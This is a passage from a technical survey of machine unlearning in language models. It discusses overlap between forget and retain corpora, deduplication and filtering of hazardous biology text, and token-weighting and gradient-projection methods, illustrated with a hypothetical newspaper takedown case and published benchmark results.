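The synthetic data could bias the result in either direction:

- The prompt told GPT-4 to use the answers as they stood and not to paraphrase. All five profiles of Professor Tadao Miyashimizu therefore contain the word "Ikebana", his hobby. Real restatements vary more, and would probably protect a fact less.
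- A unique forget professor has five profiles in the forget document, but a shared professor has only one. The forget loss therefore pushes about five times as hard on the facts that should go, which makes selective removal easier than it would be for the *Courier*'s articles.
- The model learned the professors in five epochs of extra training, shortly before unlearning. A fact like the Ostrel death toll, which a model might meet in many outlets during its original training, could be harder to dislodge.

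Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic text may lack the richness of real writing and that developers rarely have such cleanly defined corpora. They also used only one model and designated one document for forgetting. A further run could test their explanation by removing the sixty shared profiles from the forget document, unlearning the rest and testing the same shared facts. If performance on those facts still fell by nearly as much, general damage would be the main cause, whereas if it mostly held up, the overlap would be.

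### When the developer finds only part of the target

DUSK's retained documents contain nothing that should be removed. In the opposite case, the developer has found only some of the target material, and the rest is still in the retain corpus. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, using image classifiers trained on tampered data.

In one test, Goel and colleagues put a small white pattern in the corner of 1% of the training images, 500 in all, and relabelled them all as a single class. A classifier trained on these images learns to put any image with the pattern in that class. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the tampered images and measured how often the classifier correctly labelled new images with the pattern.

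Retraining from scratch without the identified images worked best when the developer had found all of them, and brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80%. Even finding 80% was not enough, though it left only 100 tampered images, or 0.2% of the training data. The same trends appeared when only 0.2% of the images were tampered with from the start, so evidently a hundred tampered images can teach the association about as well as five hundred.

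A second test swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. Retraining improved steadily as the developer identified more of the swapped images, which suggests that the sharp threshold is specific to simple associations that a model can learn from a few examples.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an existing method, did better on the white pattern. It finds weights that matter far more to the identified images than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. Given only 10% of the patterned images, it restored the classifier's accuracy on images with the pattern, but it lowered overall accuracy by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and did not help with the swapped cat and dog labels. Goel and colleagues attribute the difference between the two cases to how concentrated each effect was. A few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the patterned images as to the rest, while the ratio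 never reached 200 for the swapped labels.

The threshold result applies better to some unlearning requests than to others. In the Ostrel case, each copy in the retain corpus repeats a different article. If a search finds 80 of the 100 copies, the 20 it misses help the model retain those 20 articles but have little effect on the others. One fact repeated in many places is closer to the white pattern. If fifty forum threads give the inspector's home address and the developer removes forty, the remaining ten may be enough to keep it in the model. Goel and colleagues also assume that the identified examples are a random sample of all the bad ones. A search for leaked text tends to find the least altered copies, so the copies it misses will differ from those it finds, which makes it harder for an unlearning method to generalise from one to the other.

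*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also concludes that retraining stops being the right standard when tampered data may remain in the retained set. In *Data Duplication* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues found that under certain conditions even retraining from scratch fails to remove data when a duplicate stays in the training set.

Requests to language model developers can also be incomplete because, as Kim and colleagues note, the people who make them cannot see what the model has memorised.

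*LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) hid part of each forget text and found that unlearning worked about as well with up to roughly 30% of the data hidden. This is a milder gap than a document the developer never finds, because every text still contributed most of its words to the forget loss.

A developer can also trace a failure back to the data that caused it. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one example of the faulty behaviour and finds the tampered data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. It then retrains the model without that data. In unlearning, a developer could take a question about the target that the model still answers correctly and trace which retained documents support the answer. This could find a reworded copy that a text search had missed. However, the method's results concern poisoning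 attacks, and influence estimates for a large language model would take far more computing than a text search.

### Facts that the retained text implies

Removing every copy and restatement of a fact can leave other facts from which it can be deduced. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both can deduce the third. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the remaining facts with a given set of rules.

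Achieving this means removing the target and enough of its premises to break every route to it. A minimal set is one that does this with no fact to spare. In the example, if no other facts bear on the question, there are two minimal sets: the target with the fact about Wyatt's father, or the target with the fact about Camila's husband. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that a method removed and U* a minimal set. Wu and colleagues score the method by

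$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

and compute accuracy with the minimal set that gave the highest recall. A method that removes only the target scores a recall of 1/2. If the model knew 100 facts and the method removed the target, the fact about the father and seven unrelated facts, recall is 1 and accuracy is 91/98, or 0.93.

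Their dataset contains 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules about family relationships. They trained four models on it, then tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy once a method had reached a recall of at least 0.8. The other experiments described here did not use the Who's Harry Potter method, which overtrains a copy of the model on the target and then lowers the probability of the words that copy favours.

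| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any model. The best result was 0.77, which means that hiding one fact removed about 160 of the 700 facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little other loss, so the difficulty came from the premises that imply it. Preventing the model from deducing one target could require removing more than ten facts. Accuracy fell most on facts of the same kind as the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, it stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but was only about 0.6 for family facts.

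The forget corpus for each run contained only the target fact, and there was no retain loss. Nothing directed the methods towards the premises, so the methods could affect them only by damaging family knowledge in general. A developer who knew the premises could add one of them to the forget corpus and protect the rest, but these results don't show how well that would work.

Wu and colleagues' recall also counts remaining facts that someone could combine to deduce a forgotten one, whether or not the model itself would combine them. Outside a family tree, the remaining facts often support the forgotten one only to some degree. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Since meteorites also make craters, these two facts make it likely that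 Mount Fuji is a volcano but don't prove it. Even the family rule has exceptions, because Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes using a strong language model as an adversarial judge, and takes into account how confident the unlearned model is in each fact.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from the target to find which premises to cut. Researchers who edit facts in models usually work forwards, changing one fact and checking its consequences.

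Overlap causes a practical difficulty because the premises may be in the retain corpus, where the retain loss preserves them. In the Ostrel case, the retained report on the northern district's inspector and the staff directory together reveal the inspector's name. If the aim is to keep that name from coming out, the developer has to remove one of the two. It is better to remove the sentence in the report, because the directory also covers staff who had nothing to do with the bridge. If the *Courier* has only asked for its articles to be removed, both should stay.

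## Removing the overlap by deduplication and filtering

Once a developer knows what the request covers, they should first run the searches that take the least compute and labor, because a language model or a person won't have to read the copies that hashing has already found.

### Cleaning the *Courier*'s corpora

Suppose the *Courier* has asked for its articles to be deleted as a source. The counts below come from the Ostrel case, and the tools' error rates are assumed.

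The developer first makes a normalised copy of every document, in the plain lower-case form used for hashing and without bylines or requests to subscribe. The searches run on these copies, and training uses the original text. This step removes no documents, so there are still 1,000 forget articles and 5,000 retain documents.

Hashing then finds all twenty identical reposts, with almost no false matches. The developer should mark them but not delete them yet, because which corpus loses the text depends on who holds the rights to it. Hashing each corpus against itself also helps. If the *Courier* ran the same story twice, the forget loss gives that story twice the weight, and keeping only one copy corrects this.

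The developer uses MinHash, with 20 bands of five numbers, to look for the eighty near-duplicates. Suppose that fifty have light edits and a similarity of 0.8, twenty have 4% of their words changed and a similarity of 0.66, and ten reprint only the first 40% of an article. The match probabilities are 0.9996, 0.94 and 0.19, so the developer should expect to find about 50 + 19 + 2 = 71 copies and miss nine, eight of them excerpts. MinHash will also produce false matches. If 200 pairs of documents have a similarity of 0.3 because they quote the same long official statement, about ten pairs will match. An n-gram check removes these false matches, because two such documents of equal length share less than half of their five-word runs.

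Developers often join matching pairs into clusters, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in the same cluster. Long chains of matches can connect texts that have little in common, so the developer should compare every retain document in a cluster with the *Courier* article itself.

Restated facts need far more work than copies. With the copies set aside, suppose that 200 articles each contain three shared claims among their ten, and that there are 600 shared claims and 9,400 unique ones in total. For each claim, an embedding search retrieves the twenty nearest passages in the retain corpus, and a language model judges whether each one supports the claim. The search finds the right passage 90% of the time, and the judge recognises it 90% of the time. The judge also wrongly accepts 1% of the passages that don't support the claim. Because each unique claim is checked against twenty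 passages, its chance of at least one false flag is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%.

A second judge, which must quote the supporting words, can then check the flagged claims before a person sees them. Suppose it upholds 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones.

| After this step | Shared claims still flagged | Unique claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 486 of 600 | 1,712 of 9,400 |
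| Second judge | 462 | 171 |
| Person reads the remainder | 462 | Close to 0 |

The person reads 633 claims instead of about 2,200. At a minute each, that takes ten and a half hours instead of 37. The process still misses 138 of the 600 shared claims, mostly at the embedding search and the first judge.

This stage will also find the nine copies that MinHash missed, because a reprinted paragraph is the closest possible match for the claims in it. But a judge that considers only meaning will label them as restated facts, which stay in the retain corpus when the request is to delete a source. The developer should therefore compute n-gram overlap again for every pair that reaches the person.

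To apply the request, the developer removes the 100 copies from the retain corpus, leaving 4,900 documents, and keeps the rival papers' reports. The 138 missed claims do no harm in training, because the documents that state them would have stayed anyway. For this kind of request, the list of shared claims is mainly useful for writing test questions, and a search of a few hundred claims would probably be enough.

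If the request were to remove dangerous knowledge, the same 138 misses would be leakage. False flags would matter too. Without the second judge, the first would produce about 2,000 of them. If these were spread evenly, they would affect about a third of the remaining retain documents, and a developer who deleted every flagged document would lose that third.

Finally, the developer measures the overlap again. Repeating the same searches would miss the same texts, so a better check is to plant known leaks before cleaning starts. If the developer adds 50 paraphrases of *Courier* claims to the retain corpus and the procedure finds 38, it probably finds about three quarters of similar leaks. Someone other than the developer should write the paraphrases, and any that remain must be removed before training. The developer can also read a random sample of the documents that passed. If a sample of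 300 contains no leaks, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, which still allows for about 49 leaking documents in a corpus of 4,900.

### Mixed articles

Some forget documents contain both the target and material the model should retain. Suppose a 600-word *Courier* article has 420 words on the failed bearings and the inspector, 100 on the date and the death toll, and 80 on the town's history. If the target is the inspector's name, 30% of the article is harmless. The developer can drop the article, cut or mask its harmless passages, rewrite it to contain only the target, or move it to the retain corpus.

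| Action | Effect on the harmless part | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the article | The forget loss no longer touches it | The forget loss reaches it only through other articles |
| Cut or mask the shared passages | The forget loss no longer touches it directly | Still in the forget corpus, possibly without its context |
| Rewrite to the target alone | As with cutting | Still in the forget corpus, but in new words |
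| Move to the retain corpus | The retain loss protects it | The retain loss protects it too |

#### Dropping

Dropping an article from the forget corpus is safe if the remaining documents cover the same target well enough. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much forget text unlearning needs. A coreset is a small subset that can replace the full set. They ran RMU and NPO on Zephyr-7B with random subsets of the WMDP forget corpora. The table gives accuracy on the hazardous questions, with MMLU accuracy in brackets.

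| Forget text used | RMU, biology | NPO, biology | RMU, security | NPO, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% (58.5%) | 64.7% (58.5%) | 44.5% (58.5%) | 44.5% (58.5%) |
| All | 30.5% (57.5%) | 25.9% (52.2%) | 26.4% (57.9%) | 31.8% (56.8%) |
| A random 5% | 28.0% (56.7%) | 27.5% (54.1%) | 26.7% (57.9%) | 32.8% (57.2%) |

A random 5% of the text worked about as well as all of it, and more careful ways of choosing the subset were hardly better than random selection. Smaller subsets needed more passes, however. RMU normally makes one pass through the data, but with 1% of the biology corpus it needed more than 70 to reach the same result. Using less text therefore reduced the variety of the training data without reducing the amount of training in proportion.

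Pal and colleagues then had a language model pick out the words in each subset most relevant to the target, and unlearned with those words alone for 300 passes. This produced most of the effect. They suspect that the forget documents are so closely related that a few can stand in for the rest, and that the effect might shrink greatly if the documents were independent.

For a developer removing knowledge about pathogens, this is good evidence that a few hundred mixed papers can be dropped without weakening the result. The evidence doesn't extend to the inspector's name, which may appear in only one *Courier* article. The tests would also have missed damage to knowledge close to the target, one drawback of a narrow forget corpus, because MMLU covers little of that knowledge. Unlearning with small subsets was also less durable. After NPO on the biology corpus, further training on 600 examples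 from GSM8K brought the hazardous knowledge back faster and more fully in models that had unlearned this way.

#### Cutting or masking

The evidence on cutting text comes from *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, which masked a random share of the tokens in every WMDP forget text. With 30% masked, RMU reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions from 63.9% to 33.8%, compared with 32.3% using clean text. MMLU accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 56.9% using clean text. Masking more than 30% made forgetting noticeably weaker. In a sample text, about 89% of the words that a language model had marked as most important to the target survived the masking, which probably explains why it did so little harm.

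The harmless 30% of the *Courier* article is right at that limit, so cutting it should not impair the forgetting. But the study masked words at random and did not test shared facts, so it can't show that cutting shared passages protects those facts. MMLU scores did not improve with 30% of the text masked, but there was little reason to expect them to, since random masks hide target and harmless words alike. Deliberate cuts may also impair forgetting where random masks did not. If the name of the bridge appears only in a passage that the developer cuts, the remaining text records that an inspector approved some bearings but doesn't identify the bridge, so the text left after a cut should still name its subject.

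#### Rewriting

Rewriting a forget corpus can leave out the harmless material altogether. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, built a new forget corpus for the training method they introduced, because they judged the existing biology and security corpora to be mostly benign text. They started from WMDP questions and kept those with answers shorter than 60 characters, since many longer answers consisted mainly of harmless words. That left 189 biology and 298 security questions. They then removed the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered worse than chance, reasoning that a model can't unlearn what it doesn't know, which left 144 biology and 203 security questions. For each remaining question, GPT-4.1 wrote twenty simple sentences paraphrasing the tested fact.

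Sondej and Yang trained on only three of the twenty sentences generated for each question, because using more made unlearning worse. They suggest that the first sentences generated were better than the later ones. They also found that leaving out padding, such as the remarks about the need for careful oversight in an earlier, similarly made corpus, greatly reduced the damage to the model. They give no figures for either comparison, so three per question is only a starting point.

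*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) reuses this approach for another training method, again with three sentences per question, which gave 567 forget sentences for biology and 894 for security. It also repeats the observation that using more sentences hurts, but the two papers share authors and a generation procedure, so their observations are not independent.

Unlearning can damage retained knowledge even when the forget sentence has no harmless words left to cut. Sondej and Yang compared the weight updates for different facts in Llama-3.2-1B and found that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" would push the model to forget that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as the Paris fact. The overlap was in what the model uses to recall any capital city.

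Rewriting also changes the wording, which could be a problem when the *Courier* wants its sentences removed as well as its facts. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* offers some reassurance. It had the model rewrite every forget text while keeping the meaning, then ran NPO on the Harry Potter setting of MUSE, and the verbatim memory score fell from 99.8 to 0.06. However, every version of the forget text gave a score close to zero, so the result can't show whether rewriting weakens the effect on wording. The rewritten text did worse than the original on two other measures. The score for knowledge that should have stayed was 66.9 before unlearning, 57.2 after unlearning with the original text and 50.7 with the rewritten text. The privacy leakage score, where zero is ideal, was −42 with the original text and −53 with the rewritten text, close to the −57.5 measured before unlearning.

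Those rewrites kept all of the content, including anything harmless, so they don't test a rewrite that holds only the target. If a request covers the wording of the *Courier* article, cutting the article is safer than rewriting it. Rewriting suits requests about facts, such as the inspector's name or a step in making a pathogen. Someone should compare each rewrite with its source, because a language model that gets the name wrong produces a forget text about a person the original model learned nothing about.

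#### Moving

None of these experiments moved mixed documents, but the net weights indicate the likely result. At λ = 1, moving an article replaces the push against the inspector's name with a push in favour of it, about a fifth as strong. The developer should move an article only if it contains no target, as with a licensed agency report, or after cutting the target out.

### Filtering the retain corpus

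When an unlearning request concerns dangerous or private knowledge, the retain corpus needs cleaning even if it contains no copies of the forget corpus. The simplest method is keyword exclusion, which Li and colleagues used for WMDP's biology papers. It can miss papers that leak the target knowledge and remove harmless ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that Li and colleagues did not share their keyword list, so outsiders can't check how often either error occurred in WMDP.

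Embedding thresholds filter documents by closeness in meaning instead of by a list of words. An early example is SemDeDup, a 2023 method for shrinking web-scale training sets. It clusters documents by their embeddings and, where several in a cluster are closer than a chosen threshold, keeps one. This avoids training on the same content repeatedly, but it doesn't prevent leakage. If twelve forum threads repeat the inspector's address, SemDeDup would leave one of them in the retain corpus, and an unlearning developer needs to remove all twelve. The developer should instead compare retain documents with the forget corpus, and either remove every document above the similarity threshold or send it to a judge.

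A multi-stage filter uses a quick test to decide which documents to check with a slower one. O'Brien and colleagues built such a filter to remove text related to biological threats from the data for pretraining, the main stage of a model's training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. A developer could use the same kind of filter on a retain corpus, although O'Brien and colleagues were not using it for unlearning.

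One filtering pipeline used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of WMDP's biology forget papers. It kept the 6,178 terms that were, by its measure, at least 40% as common in those papers as in general ones. Documents containing two or more of these terms went to ModernBERT, a small language model trained as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. The classifier read long documents in pieces and rejected a document if any piece scored above a threshold. Building and running the two stages took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

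The blocklist caught 98.0% of the target documents in a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, but only 58.3% of the documents it flagged were targets. Those figures and the size of the test set imply that it flagged a little over half of the harmless documents. Precision dropped to 44.0% when the test also included web pages that the list had already flagged. Precision depends on the mixture of documents, so in ordinary web text, where few pages concern dangerous biology, a far larger share of the flagged pages would be harmless.

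The share of documents the filter removed depended heavily on its settings. The figures below cover the main pretraining data (about 410 million web documents) and a smaller second stage with more scientific text.

| Filter | Removed from the main data | Removed from the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier at a threshold of 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
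| Blocklist, then classifier at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.0105, the classifier rejects a document if it gives any piece slightly more than a 1% chance of being a target. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much, and they say that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. The documents that this stricter two-stage filter removed from the second stage included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19, a page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code.

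Yet the looser filter limited hazardous knowledge almost as well as the stricter one. The table compares four of the models. The first column averages scores on two tests of hazardous biology knowledge, and the last averages scores on four general tests, including MMLU.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the second stage | Hazardous biology | MMLU | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
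| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 30.4% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 30.5% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Adding the classifier to the second stage roughly halved the number of documents that stage removed and raised the hazardous-knowledge score by only half a point. The differences among the filtered models are probably too small to rank them. The third model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one on one of the general tests, which asks for the last word of a passage, but removing biology text is unlikely to have caused this gain.

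Mistakenly filtering out a harmless document has different effects in pretraining and in unlearning. A model that never reads a particular virology page during pretraining may still learn the same material from other documents. During unlearning, the model already knows the material and the forget loss tends to degrade it, so removing the page from the retain corpus leaves that knowledge less protected.

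### The cost of strict filtering

The harmless documents that a strict filter removes are mostly those closest to the target, because they share its vocabulary and subject. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "inactivated vaccine". A retain corpus without any documents that use such terms would contain very little medical research. It could still protect the model's knowledge of history and arithmetic, but it would not help the model distinguish making a vaccine from making a weapon. In Tian and colleagues' results on private facts, a retain loss on unrelated text protected almost none of the answers that the model should have kept.

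General tests tend to miss this damage. When Li and colleagues' model lost half of its virology score, its overall MMLU score did not show the loss. O'Brien and colleagues used a closer test by scoring high-school and college biology separately from the other subjects, but they left out virology because it overlaps with the hazardous questions. That is reasonable for measuring clearly harmless biology, but virology is the subject where a filter would do the most harm.

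A developer therefore needs questions about the target, harmless subjects close to it, and distant subjects. For a pathogen, the second group might cover vaccination, hospital hygiene and how viruses enter cells. If the model still answers questions about the target, the filter may be too loose or the training too weak. If it fails on the target and the neighbouring subjects but does well on distant ones, the filter may be too strict, or the forget corpus may contain harmless virology. Repeating the run with the unfiltered retain corpus helps to separate these two causes. If the model scores much better on neighbouring subjects in that run, the filter caused the lower scores.

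A hypothetical retain corpus of 5,000 biology papers illustrates the tradeoff in choosing a similarity threshold. One hundred of the papers describe part of the unlearning target, and their similarity to the forget corpus is normally distributed with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Another 1,000 are harmless papers on neighbouring subjects, whose similarity is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The other 3,900 are too dissimilar to the forget corpus for the threshold to affect them.

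| Papers removed above this similarity | Leaking papers removed, of 100 | Harmless neighbours removed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 76 | 67 |
| 0.65 | 98 | 309 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 removes 22 more leaking papers and 242 more harmless ones. A developer using RMU has more reason to filter this strictly than one using gradient ascent, because a single leaked copy protects its text from unlearning far more under RMU.

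With a real corpus, the developer doesn't know these curves and has to compare thresholds by training. Three or four short runs with the same number of steps are enough to start with. Another run, with an equal number of documents removed at random, shows whether the filter has any effect beyond shrinking the corpus. The developer should choose the neighbouring questions before filtering, because questions drawn from the filtered corpus would cover only the subjects that remained. The retain weight may need adjusting for each threshold, since training on text close to the target does more to preserve the target knowledge.

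Small differences between the runs mean little. When Pal and colleagues repeated unlearning with different random 5% subsets, the standard deviation of the hazardous score was between about 0.8 and 4.2 points, depending on the method and subject. The developer should therefore repeat runs with similar scores. Among the thresholds that bring the target score low enough, the loosest is usually the best choice, because a stricter one removes more neighbouring text to lower the score further than the request requires. If no threshold brings the score low enough, a stricter filter may not help, and the developer should check the forget corpus and the training method before removing more text.

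The developer can also edit the retain corpus. If only one paragraph of a virology paper covers the target, the developer can cut that paragraph and keep the rest. Documents that must be removed entirely can be replaced with new text. For a dataset of answers that encourage cruelty to animals, Sondej and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful example into a harmless one with nearly the same sentences, changing "torture" to "nurture" and "knife" to "brush". This contrast set, as they call it, teaches a model to keep everything about the example except the harm. A similarity filter would remove these rewrites because they nearly match the harmful examples.

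Sondej and colleagues used the contrast set to train the five methods they compared with their own, RepSelect. On Llama-3.1-8B, those methods reduced harmful answers about as much as RepSelect, but brief training on similar harmful text restored the answers almost completely. Good retain text can protect the boundary of the target without making the removal last.

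## Training when some overlap remains

Cleaning rarely removes all of the overlap, and when the request is to delete a source, the developer leaves some in on purpose, such as the rival papers' reports on the Ostrel Bridge. Part of the conflict also comes from the model itself. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles, varying how much of the training confined biology to its own small set of weights. They unlearned biology from all six with the same data and methods. Under two of the three methods, at the same level of forgetting, the models with the most separate biology lost about a quarter as much performance on other subjects as the most mixed model. Under the third, they lost about three quarters as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

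A developer who has to unlearn from an existing model can't choose how it stores knowledge, but can change the training step.

### Choosing which words to forget

A *Courier* article contains the inspector's name and hundreds of ordinary words, and a forget loss on all of them damages the model's general command of English. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, weight each token by how much its removal would cost on the retain corpus. Let $R(\theta)$ be the retain loss, $R^*$ its lowest possible value, $\ell_f^i(\theta)$ the forget loss on token i and $\ell_f^{\min}$ the lowest value that the forget loss can take. The retain conflict of a set of tokens A is

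$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta\Big[R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A}\big(\ell_f^i(\theta) - \ell_f^{\min}\big)\Big]$$

Neither part can be negative, so the conflict is near zero only if some model forgets every token in A completely and still does as well as possible on the retain corpus. The conflict is low for the inspector's name, which no retain document needs, and high for the word "of", which almost every retain document needs.

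An identical copy shows the other extreme. Yüce and colleagues use the forget loss $p^\beta \log p$, where p is the token's probability. It has a floor of $-1/(e\beta)$. Suppose that the retain corpus contains the same token after the same words, with equal weight, and that the model can set p freely. The bracket becomes

$$-\log p + p^\beta \log p + \frac{1}{e\beta} = (-\log p)(1 - p^\beta) + \frac{1}{e\beta}$$

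which is lowest at p = 1. The conflict is therefore $1/(e\beta)$, or 0.37 for β = 1, and the best compromise leaves the copied token fully intact.

The method relies on a separation assumption. The tokens specific to the forget corpus must together have a conflict of at most ε, while every other token must have a conflict of at least ε + δ on its own, for some δ > 0. Suppose the developer fixes the number of tokens to select and finds the model and selection that together give the lowest total loss. Adding tokens to a set never lowers its conflict, so a selection with even one token that isn't specific to the forget corpus has a conflict of at least ε + δ, while a selection of only specific tokens has a conflict of at most ε. The best selection therefore contains only specific tokens, provided that the fixed number is no larger than the number of specific tokens.

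Yüce and colleagues accept that real language may follow this split only approximately. The inspector's surname may also be the name of a town, and the developer has to guess how many tokens to select. Gaps and leaks in the retain corpus cause errors too:

- If a retained forum thread repeats the inspector's address, suppressing the address harms the retain loss, so the method protects it as it would protect grammar.
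- If no retain document gives the death toll, suppressing it costs nothing, and the method treats it as specific to the *Courier* even though every outlet reported it.
- If a rival paper gives the death toll in other words, the definition doesn't settle the matter. It asks whether any setting of the weights satisfies both losses, and a large model might give the number in the rival's sentence but not in the *Courier*'s.

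Computing the conflict directly would take a full training run for each token, so Yüce and colleagues learn an approximation during unlearning:

1. A small linear scorer reads the model's activations at each forget token and gives a score between 0 and 1. Every token starts at 0.5.
2. With the scores fixed, the developer updates the model on the retain loss plus the forget loss, multiplied token by token by the scores.
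3. With the model fixed, the developer updates the scorer to lower the same total. One penalty pushes scores towards 0 or 1, and another keeps their average near the chosen share.
4. Training alternates between the two updates.

The retain loss doesn't include the scores, so it affects the scorer only by changing the model. Tokens that stay suppressed despite the retain updates have a lower forget loss, so the scorer learns to give them higher scores.

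Yüce and colleagues removed 10% of TOFU's author profiles from Llama-3.1-8B and had a language model judge the answers to rephrased questions. Their net score is the percentage drop on the forget questions minus the percentage drop on the retained ones. Their method scored 91.7, compared with 85.9 for RMU. When they removed ten real people in the RWKU benchmark from a smaller model, their method scored 58.7, compared with 51.9 for the next best method, but its answers to the retained questions still got 22.7% worse.

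They also tested how much the choice of tokens matters, using Llama-3.2-1B and labels that mark the tokens that truly carry the target facts.

| Token weights | Forget loss | Forgetting | Retain damage | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 39.5 |
| True labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 | 86.2 |
| None | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Learned scores | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 27.2 |
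| Learned scores | Bounded, with the score also in the exponent | 84.4 | 6.3 | 78.1 |

Gradient ascent with perfect labels did slightly worse than a bounded loss with no labels, so a developer should fix the loss before working on the token weights. Yüce and colleagues ran each final evaluation only once. TOFU's fictional authors share no facts with one another, so the results show that the method preserves ordinary language but give little evidence about its effect on facts that both corpora support.

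*SHRED* chooses which tokens to target without a retain corpus, which avoids leakage from one. Even in memorised text, a model gives names, relations and actions a lower probability than grammar, so the method targets low-probability tokens. But this rule would not separate the death toll from the inspector's name, because the death toll carries as much information.

### Letting the retain loss win

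Xiao and colleagues leave the forget text unchanged and change how each training step combines the gradient of the forget loss, $g_f$, with the gradient of the retain loss, $g_r$. They treat retention as the main task and forgetting as a side task that must not harm it. Training moves the weights against both gradients, so the two conflict when their inner product is negative.

PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, removes the conflicting part of the forget gradient. When $g_f \cdot g_r < 0$, it replaces $g_f$ with

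$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

and the step uses $\alpha g_r + \gamma \tilde g_f$, where α and γ weight the two tasks. Xiao and colleagues apply the projection separately to each module of the network, so that a conflict in one does not alter the update in another.

SAGO, their own method, decides weight by weight. If the two gradients have opposite signs for a weight, the step uses only the retain gradient there; otherwise it uses only the forget gradient:

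$$g_i = \begin{cases}\alpha\, g_{r,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\,g_{r,i} < 0\\ \gamma\, g_{f,i} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In a two-weight model with $g_r = (2, 1)$, $g_f = (-5, 4)$ and α = γ = 1, adding the gradients gives (−3, 5). Its inner product with $g_r$ is −1, so the step raises the retain loss. PCGrad gives (−0.6, 6.2), with an inner product of 5, so the retain loss falls overall even though the first weight moves in the direction that raises it. SAGO gives (2, 4), with an inner product of 8, and both weights move in the direction that lowers the retain loss.

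Xiao and colleagues tested both methods on Zephyr-7B with WMDP, using Wikitext as the retain corpus, and on Llama-3-8B with RWKU. For RWKU, they trained the model to forget 50 people and used Wikipedia passages about 50 others as the retain corpus. The WMDP columns below give accuracy, and the RWKU columns give ROUGE-L for questions about the people to be forgotten and about closely related subjects.

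| Forget loss and combination | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Removed people | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.8% | 83.2 | 85.1 |
| Gradient ascent, added | 24.7% | 25.1% | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| Gradient ascent, PCGrad | 24.5% | 53.0% | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| Gradient ascent, SAGO | 26.0% | 54.1% | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| SimNPO, added | 26.1% | 26.7% | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7% | 56.4% | 13.3 | 53.5 |
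| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2% | 57.4% | 12.9 | 56.9 |

Both methods restored MMLU scores with little loss in forgetting, and most of that gain came from PCGrad. However, even the best run lost a third of its score on the related subjects. Wikitext shares little with the biology papers, so the WMDP results measure how well the methods protect general ability but provide little evidence about facts that appear in both corpora.

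### What projection does to shared text

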